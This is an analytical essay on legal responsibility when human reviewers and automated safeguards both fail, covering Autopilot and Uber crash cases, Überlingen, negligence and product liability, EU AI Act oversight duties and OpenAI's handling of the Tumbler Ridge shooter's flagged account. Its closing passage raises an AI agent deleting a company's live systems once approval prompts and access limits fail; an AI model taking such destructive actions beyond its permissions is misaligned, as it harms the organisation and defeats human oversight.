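Tesla described Autopilot as able to keep a car in its lane, maintain its distance from traffic and change lanes. None of these functions would stop the car at a red light, so only the driver could. According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, a Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes. Aziz Riad's failure to brake therefore easily passes the but-for test.

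Tesla's design may pass it too. Ford and General Motors mostly limited their similar systems to freeways and used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system that was supposed to keep drivers attentive, on the same day that a court ordered Aziz Riad to pay $23,000 in restitution. A lawyer suing Tesla for one of the families said limiting Autopilot to freeways would likely have prevented the crash, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that Tesla's engineers should have known that people would trust such systems too much.

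### The managers convicted after Überlingen

Swiss prosecutors charged managers after a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. All 71 people on board the two planes died. Peter Nielsen, a controller at the Swiss company Skyguide, was handling the traffic alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the visual collision warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

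Nielsen noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. The warning systems on both planes then worked, telling the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their system, but the Russian crew followed Nielsen instead of theirs, so both planes descended.

German investigators found that Skyguide had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. Nielsen never stood trial. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

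### Who should face charges?

There are good reasons to charge the last person who could have intervened. Vasquez had a clear duty, was probably able to prevent the death, and had a camera pointed at her. If a company's failings excused all its employees, a safety driver could watch television on the job without risking prosecution. Prosecuting one driver may also deter others from using their phones.

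But the threat of punishment can only affect what people choose to do. It can deter a safety driver from taking out a phone, but it cannot keep anyone attentive for hours. Managers can do more to prevent harm. Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, so restoring the second operator or the emergency braking would have protected people on every trip. Managers also had time to think about these decisions. Charging only the operator gives managers less reason to change anything and makes the operator a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

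It is difficult to prove that a particular manager committed a crime. Simester defends the principle that nobody should be able to make another person a criminal, which is partly why the common law does not generally convict people for what their employees do. A prosecutor would have to show that a manager was personally reckless or grossly negligent. Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, and the NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be technically reasonable. Arizona had few testing rules that a manager could have broken. Different people may also have made each decision, without any of them knowing how little protection was left.

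Uber's record on phones looks like the most promising evidence for charging a manager. The company had caught 18 operators using phones, yet it kept operators alone in the cars and rarely checked the video. If one manager knew all of this, a charge of recklessness would have been plausible. At Skyguide, the practice of leaving one controller alone had gone on for years, which made it easier to ask which managers should have stopped it.

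Failures by both Vasquez and Uber's managers could be causes of the same death, so prosecutors did not have to choose between them. Charging Vasquez was defensible if she was watching television, but Polk's decision to clear Uber in March 2019 seems premature, because it came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on how the company had supervised its operators.

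## Who pays: negligence and product liability

Uber faced no criminal charges over Elaine Herzberg's death but reached a civil settlement with her family, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. A civil claim is easier to prove than a crime because the injured person usually only has to show that their case is more likely true than not. Several parties can also owe money for the same injury. Claims over failed safeguards mostly rest on negligence, which is about how someone behaved, or on product liability, which is about what a company sold.

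### How much care a reviewer owes

People are negligent if they had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have in their position, and caused an injury as a result. A pharmacist is compared with a reasonably competent pharmacist who has the same screen and workload. This test is close to the one for fair blame but harsher in one respect, because a pharmacist who tries hard but is not very good at the job may deserve little blame and still be negligent.

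US courts sometimes decide what a reasonable person would have done with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an overdose causes $100,000 of harm on average, and one order in 10,000 contains an overdose that a careful reading would catch. Reading an order carefully is then worth $10. If it takes 30 seconds of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so a pharmacist who has the time and skips the reading is negligent. But a pharmacist with 400 orders an hour has nine seconds for each. Only the hospital can pay for the other 21 seconds, and by the same arithmetic it is negligent if it doesn't.

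Htin thinks the formula breaks down when an AI system detects tumours from patterns that no clinician can see, because the burden of checking its answer "approaches infinity". That seems too pessimistic, because the formula still gives the right result: the clinician was not careless to miss an error that no amount of looking would reveal. The hospital may still have been careless to count that clinician as a safeguard.

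Htin wants the law to require more of organisations that deploy AI, including training staff for when it fails. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. Htin would also treat some high-stakes systems as defective if they lack "friction", such as making a judge write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. A court should be wary of requiring that measure, since the physicians in the heart-sound trial who had to answer first did no better. It would make more sense for the court to ask whether the hospital had tested its own arrangement.

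### When a product is defective

A patient who sues the maker of a dose checker under strict product liability does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a manufacturing fault in one item, a bad design shared by all of them, or an inadequate warning. (US courts have not settled when software by itself counts as a product.)

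Florida, where the main case on this subject arose, has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

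Suppose a supplier sells a dose checker that ignores anything below twelve times the normal dose. A hospital would probably expect it to catch a tenfold overdose, so it may fail the first test. Under the second test, the patient would propose a lower alert threshold, and the supplier would reply that hundreds of false alarms a day would make pharmacists ignore the real ones.

A maker does not have to produce the safest possible design or prevent every kind of misuse. But another person's carelessness does not relieve a maker of liability if the maker should have expected it. Carelessness relieves the maker only if it was the sole legal cause of the injury, for instance because it was too bizarre to plan for. A maker can expect inattention from someone who supervises a machine that nearly always works. It is harder to determine how much the maker must do about it.

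### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to American Airlines, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

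"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' drive at 62 mph.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Bloom decided what could go to a jury. About 66 seconds before the crash, the screen showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The next alert, also visual, came 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot switched itself off.

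In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on that drive. Each lockout lasted until he pulled over and shifted into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did little to restrict his use of the system further.

### What each side argued

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging three design faults. Tesla answered each in court and again in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025).

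| What the car lacked | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had such a block in 2019, and that was a hands-free system |
| Better monitoring of the driver | The car did not make sure that drivers watched the road, and a lockout was easy to reset | Only four cars used cameras for this, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
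| Braking for the obstacles it had detected | The car saw the Tahoe in time to brake or sound an alarm | No car in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a parked vehicle outside its lane while the driver pressed the accelerator |

Tesla's answer about braking is the strongest of the three. Its engineers, like Uber's, had to weigh missed obstacles against false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Tesla also said the software that detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car.

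The answer about monitoring is much weaker. McGee had a hand on the wheel but was looking at the floor, so the sensor registered him as engaged when he was not, which was the fault the plaintiffs were complaining about. Tesla could hardly call the problem unforeseeable, because after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention.

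The plaintiffs also pointed to Tesla's publicity, including a video in which the company described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Elon Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

A defect in the monitoring would make Tesla liable only if better monitoring would have changed what happened. Tesla said it would not have. McGee drove that road every week and knew he had to brake for the stop sign himself. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have crashed at the same junction without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

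But McGee also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Someone can know that watching the road is their job and still take more risks because they think the machine will catch a mistake. Another expert, Alan Moore, thought that locking McGee out for a week after three forced disengagements would have prevented the crash. Judge Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other possibility. A jury could find it more likely than not that Tesla's design was a substantial factor, and an injury can have more than one legal cause.

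Wright considers each failure separately. McGee's failure to watch the road and brake was a but-for cause because looking up would plainly have given him time to stop. Tesla's failure to make the car stop for an obstruction was also a but-for cause. Tesla's failure to keep McGee's eyes on the road was a but-for cause only if McGee, once looking, would have noticed the danger and braked in time.

On Wright's account, an attentive driver or automatic braking alone could have prevented the death. That holds only if Tesla could have built a car that braked in those conditions. If Tesla is right that nobody could in 2019, McGee was the only safeguard, and the case against Tesla depends on how it treated that safeguard. The plaintiffs could still win on that basis, because a driver who looked up would have had 11 seconds to react.

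(Wright describes the jury as having found Tesla negligent. In fact the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal.)

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, as Cases of Note (2025) reports. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating anyone. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

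Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July 2026.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), three trade groups join the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in supporting Tesla and calling the verdict an "innovation tax". They say the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without several more, so companies will now offer none. But the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot also reduced protection by making drivers less attentive. The objection would be good if Autopilot only added protection, as a seat belt does. If a feature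 weakens one safeguard while adding another, it is reasonable to ask its maker to deal with both effects.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and the Washington Legal Foundation argues that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings committed neither. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The Foundation also argues that McGee was mostly at fault, but this is a poor argument because the jury's percentages measure Tesla's fault relative to McGee's. A company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than a driver who was looking for his phone at 62 mph.

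Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs had distracted the jury by accusing the company of hiding crash data, and said in August 2025 that the judge had found no bad faith. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

The division of fault could also affect the punitive damages, which Tesla says Florida caps at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its own share, $42.6 million, which would make it about $128 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the award to the amount of that share.

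### Dividing the bill

The jury's percentages reflect how far each party fell short. They can't be shares of causation, because if McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were both but-for causes, removing either one would have prevented the death. Turning the percentages into payments is called apportionment, and the rules for it vary by jurisdiction.

In a hypothetical case, a patient loses $100,000 because of an overdose, and a court finds the hospital 60% at fault and the supplier of the dose checker 40%. Under *several liability*, each owes only its own share, $60,000 and $40,000, while *joint and several liability* lets the patient collect the full $100,000 from either one.

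| Who can pay | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The hospital pays $60,000 and the supplier $40,000 | The patient can collect $100,000 from either, and the two then settle up at $60,000 and $40,000 |
| Only the supplier | The supplier pays $40,000 and the patient loses $60,000 | The supplier pays $100,000 |
| Only the hospital | The hospital pays $60,000 and the patient loses $40,000 | The hospital pays $100,000 |

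If the supplier has paid the patient $100,000, it can claim the hospital's $60,000 share through a *contribution claim*. When both are solvent, the two rules therefore lead to the same final division, though under joint and several liability the patient does not have to pursue two defendants. When the hospital is bankrupt, the contribution claim is worthless, so the supplier bears the hospital's $60,000 under joint and several liability, and the patient bears it under the other rule.

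Several liability seems fairer to a party with a small share of the fault, because it would be harsh to make a supplier found 5% at fault pay for everything. But the supplier's defect may have been a full cause of the injury, and the patient did nothing wrong, so there is even less reason to make the patient bear the loss.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. If $70,000 of the patient's loss is economic and the hospital is bankrupt, the supplier pays all of that plus 40% of the other $30,000, so the patient receives $82,000.

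Florida mostly uses several liability, under which each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, so Tesla does not owe McGee's 67%. That share of the $129 million is about $86 million, and unless McGee could pay close to that amount in a settlement, Benavides's family and Angulo will not receive most of it. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would have had to pay whatever McGee had not.

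The same percentages can have a very different effect when the injured person is the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most US states, a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, so *Benavides* was an unusually good case for the plaintiffs.

California is one of the exceptions, and a driver there who is 67% at fault can still collect the remaining third of the damages. That may be one reason Tesla settled a claim in September 2026, on confidential terms, over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in California in 2023. Tesla said he had ignored its warnings, while his side said its advertising had led him to believe that the car would drive itself. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit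 Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury trial.

### Reviewers who are employees

McGee was Tesla's customer, but a pharmacist is the hospital's employee, and an employer generally has to pay for injuries that its employees negligently cause while doing their jobs. This *vicarious liability* applies even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a court finds the pharmacist 50% at fault and the hospital's managers 10%, the hospital owes the combined 60%.

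In a civil claim, an employer gains little by blaming its own reviewer. A hospital, for example, would still owe the patient the same amount. A carmaker can save a great deal by blaming its customer, at least under several liability, because it doesn't have to pay the customer's share of the damages. Elish's moral crumple zone therefore benefits a company most when the person who takes the blame is not its employee.

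Employers are usually not liable in this way for independent contractors. A hospital that hired an outside firm to review its orders might not be liable for the reviewer's mistake, but it could still be negligent itself for choosing a firm that gave its reviewers nine seconds per order.

### The EU's new rules for products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. If a country misses that deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

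Under Article 13, a maker's liability to the injured person stays the same if the damage was caused by both a defect and the act or omission of a third party, such as a reviewer who fails. The supplier of a defective dose checker would owe a patient the same amount even if a pharmacist had ignored the overdose, though it could seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows it. On the facts of *Benavides*, a maker would owe compensation for the whole loss, not a third of it. The 1985 directive had a similar rule. A court may reduce or refuse the award if the injured person was careless, so McGee could not have relied on Article 13 to excuse his own inattention if he had been the one hurt.

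Article 10 helps injured people prove their case. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

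A further presumption, the one that matters most for AI, covers complicated products. It applies when a system is so complex that the victim would have great trouble showing how it led to the injury, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's description omits the second condition. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The directive doesn't remove the difficulty that arises when two safeguards must both work to prevent harm. Article 13 applies when both the defect and the third party caused the damage, but the directive does not define causation. In the pump case, the valve's maker could try to rebut the presumption of causation by showing that nobody pressed the button, so a working valve would not have saved the patient. A court that uses the but-for test might accept this argument, and Article 13 would then not apply, but a court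 that uses something like the NESS test would reject it and hold the maker liable in full.

The directive covers makers and some other companies in the supply chain, such as importers. A patient suing the hospital over how it used the product has to rely on national law, which usually requires proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

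### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does because the machine acted on its own.

The law creates no new liability, though. A patient still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people were at fault. A supplier in California therefore cannot argue in its defense that its dose checker acted autonomously, but it can argue that the pharmacist should have read the order. If the damages for the patient's pain and suffering were $30,000, every ten percentage points of fault shifted to the hospital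 would reduce the supplier's share of those damages by $3,000.

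## What organisations owe when they run both safeguards

A supplier can pay a patient's damages without explaining why its dose checker missed the overdose. Tesla's settlement over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, for instance, is confidential. An injured patient usually wants an explanation as well as money. The hospital's other patients usually want an explanation too, because they depend on the same pharmacist and dose checker.

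Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats it as a relation defined by who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

An organisation can have a duty to explain an incident even when nobody did anything wrong. Suppose the dose checker failed because of an error that no reasonable test would have found, and the pharmacist checked the order carefully but misread 50 as 5. Nobody deserves blame, and the hospital may owe no damages, but it should still have to find out what happened, tell the patient, and show what it will change. It chose the two safeguards and how they connect, and it holds the logs, so nobody else can explain what happened.

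The duty to explain the overdose to a regulator is not a penalty for it, although answering is expensive and unpleasant even for a hospital that did nothing wrong. Penalties apply if the hospital refuses to answer, lies, or finds a defect and leaves it in place, because those are real faults.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* also describes how a company can use the machine as a scapegoat, for example by pointing to a guarantee that allows a small rate of errors. If a supplier promises that its dose checker misses at most 5% of overdoses, a single miss doesn't break the promise. But someone decided that 5% was acceptable for a newborn ward, and the parents can reasonably ask that person to explain the decision.

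### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, or AI that sorts job applicants.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the wording reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, the design must enable the overseers to:

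- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- bring the system to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when people follow the instructions.

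These duties cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think a reviewer needs:

| What the reviewer needs | What the provider owes | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Ways to override and stop the system | Authority to use them |
| Knowledge of the risk | Output and limits that people can understand | Competent, trained reviewers |
| Self-control | Help in staying aware of automation bias | "Necessary support" |
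| Intentions that fit the job | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. Article 14 of the Act mentions the problem but Article 26 does not, even though the deployer sets the overseer's workload. If a pharmacist gets 400 orders an hour, the supplier can put a warning about over-reliance on the screen, but only the deployer can give the pharmacist enough time to read the orders.

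An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest criticises laws of this kind for requiring an overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer can oversee. This criticism is slightly too harsh for Article 26, which also requires that overseers have authority and support. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision, so a hospital could claim that nine seconds per order is all the support its pharmacists need, and a regulator would have to prove otherwise.

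The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the main deadline. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could interfere with later study of the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025) notes that a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities immediately, and takes over the reporting if it cannot reach the provider.

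The European Commission's draft guidance would require suppliers to report harm from their products even when the causal link is indirect, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025). The supplier of the dose checker would therefore have to report a missed overdose even though a pharmacist could have cancelled the order. This closes most of a loophole that would otherwise let suppliers stay silent whenever a reviewer had also made a mistake.

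The pump case is harder, because the valve's maker could again argue that its valve made no difference if nobody pressed "stop". An authority should not accept that as a reason for silence, because the next pharmacist may press the button and find the pump still running.

### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices.

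| Duty | Who owes it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | All providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of those models | Applies |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | Providers, and sometimes deployers | Not postponed by name, but hard to apply |
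| Design for oversight, assign competent reviewers, keep logs (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |

It is unclear whether Article 73, in the third row, binds anyone at present. It applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. The rule for general-purpose models does not have this problem, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change the duties of those models' providers.

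Even after 2028, some hospitals may never have to comply. The new duties do not cover a system that was already on the market at the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the whole model, so a supplier that sells one unit of its dose checker before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to put off design changes, even ones that would give the reviewer a better screen.

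### Reviewers in name only

A hospital could meet all of these duties on paper and still have a pharmacist who stops no errors. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, criticises the assumptions that lead to this and describes a real failure for each.

One assumption is that reviewers can use their authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the program, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

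Reviewers also need to want to catch errors. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and issued notices of debt. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without checking properly because their managers set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy. The employees had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice, but the organisation gave them the wrong aim. This is the one need for which the AI Act sets no specific duty.

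The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS chose most of its cases because oversight had failed in them, so they do not show how often reviewers succeed. It makes a stronger point when it warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect a reviewer to catch its errors. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating alone. The hospital could ask whether it would use the ordering system without a pharmacist checking it. If it would not, it needs evidence that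 the pharmacist catches errors.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for how much a reviewer can do. It treats the reviewer as an "oracle", which in the theory of computation is a source that a program can consult for answers it cannot work out itself. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. In an *endpoint action*, the machine does its work and then the person makes one choice that settles the result, such as picking one of three drugs. In an *involved interaction*, the machine consults the person repeatedly, and the answers change what it does next.

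A pharmacist who can only accept or reject a proposed dose is a trivial monitor, whether the system requires approval or allows a veto. An approval button alone therefore does not solve a hospital's oversight problem.

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to encourage involved interaction, because it gives the reviewer more influence and leaves a record of questions and answers. But they also say that the more the person and the machine work together, the harder it is to tell whose contribution led to the harm, and they call this trade-off unavoidable. That seems too strong, because an investigator with the record can rerun the system with one of the pharmacist's answers changed, several times if its output varies, and see whether it still proposes 50 milligrams.

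They also worry that reviewers will be scapegoated. They would hold a reviewer liable for a system's failure only if the reviewer was malicious or seriously negligent, and even then they think the designers should have built in checks against such people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how the scapegoating starts. An organisation relies on a nurse's professional judgement about when to trust a medical chatbot, instead of studying whether the chatbot suits the ward. When the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, people blame the nurse for not noticing.

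Chiodo and colleagues' main example is Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe. They write that she bore both criminal and civil liability and that the law did not hold Uber accountable at all, but they overlook Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family. The nurse with the chatbot is a better example of a scapegoat than Vasquez, who was watching television and might well count as seriously negligent under their own exception.

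### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit against the company calls "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She kept talking to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police when the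 company flagged the first account.

The two sides agree on that much. They disagree about what happened inside OpenAI and about what it owed anyone:

| Disputed point | What the victims' lawyers allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers wanted | Its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police | It disputes the lawyers' account of its internal decisions |
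| Who made the decision | Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and policy, or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified this | Lehane had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role |
| How ChatGPT behaved | OpenAI was negligent and aided the attacker | ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times |
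| Whether OpenAI had to warn the police | It should have done so | It had no legal duty to |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, refers to "our original referral decision", so people at the company considered going to the police. The published policy is to notify the police when a conversation shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Kwon says the staff who apply such standards also have to protect users' privacy.

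This argument has some merit. Suppose a company's systems flag 10,000 users a year for violent talk, and five of them would go on to attack someone. If the company reported all 10,000, the police would receive 2,000 reports for every real attacker, most of them about people writing fiction or venting. But OpenAI's policy relies heavily on the word "imminent", which fits someone on the way to a school with a gun but could exclude almost anyone whose attack is still eight months away.

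OpenAI's reviewers depended on alerts, since they could hardly read everyone's conversations. In June 2025 the alert worked, and people had the chance to act on it. If OpenAI's statement is right, nobody recognised that the second account belonged to a banned user. A ban is a safeguard that depends on recognising users who return. The ban may even have made the reviewers' job harder, because a new account has no history of earlier flags.

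It therefore matters a great deal how the second account went unnoticed. If she used a new name, address and device, OpenAI may have had no reasonable way to link the accounts. If she used the same phone number, OpenAI could easily have checked for a match, and either didn't check or ignored the result. It also matters whether OpenAI's systems ever alerted a person to the 1,800 refusals, because although each refusal was a safeguard that worked, so many to one user were also a warning.

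It is also hard to say whether either failure caused the deaths. A report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting only if the police had responded in a way that still made a difference in February. Recognising the second account would mainly have given OpenAI another chance to report her, with a stronger case than the first time because she had come back after a ban for planning gun violence.

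Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and on 2 September another 30 people who were at the school filed complaints in San Francisco. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had brought on the new lawsuits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government has since joined the plaintiffs. In early December a judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, with only narrow redactions (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

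On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court recognised such a duty for therapists in the 1970s.

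On this argument, OpenAI is like a passer-by at the open railway gate. The plaintiffs can reply that it is more like Pittwood, the gatekeeper, because it took on a job when it built a system to detect violent plans, hired investigators and published a policy on calling the police. OpenAI could answer that this reasoning would punish companies for monitoring their users, since a company that never did so would not know about the plans and would therefore have no duty to act.

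That is a good reason not to base the duty on monitoring alone. But lawmakers could require companies both to monitor and to report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises governments for letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring this. He says the only people now looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

If OpenAI wins its motion, it may never have to disclose what its investigators recommended, because outsiders obtain such records mainly through lawsuits that go ahead. Altman's apology is no substitute for those records, because he chose what to apologise for and nobody could make him answer further questions.

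### An AI agent with its user's access

OpenAI's two safeguards failed in different ways and at different times. With AI agents, one decision can remove both at once.

Companies usually use two safeguards to protect their computer systems from an agent's mistakes. The agent asks a person before it does anything risky, and its account can reach only what the task requires. Either safeguard should be enough to stop the agent from deleting the company's live systems.

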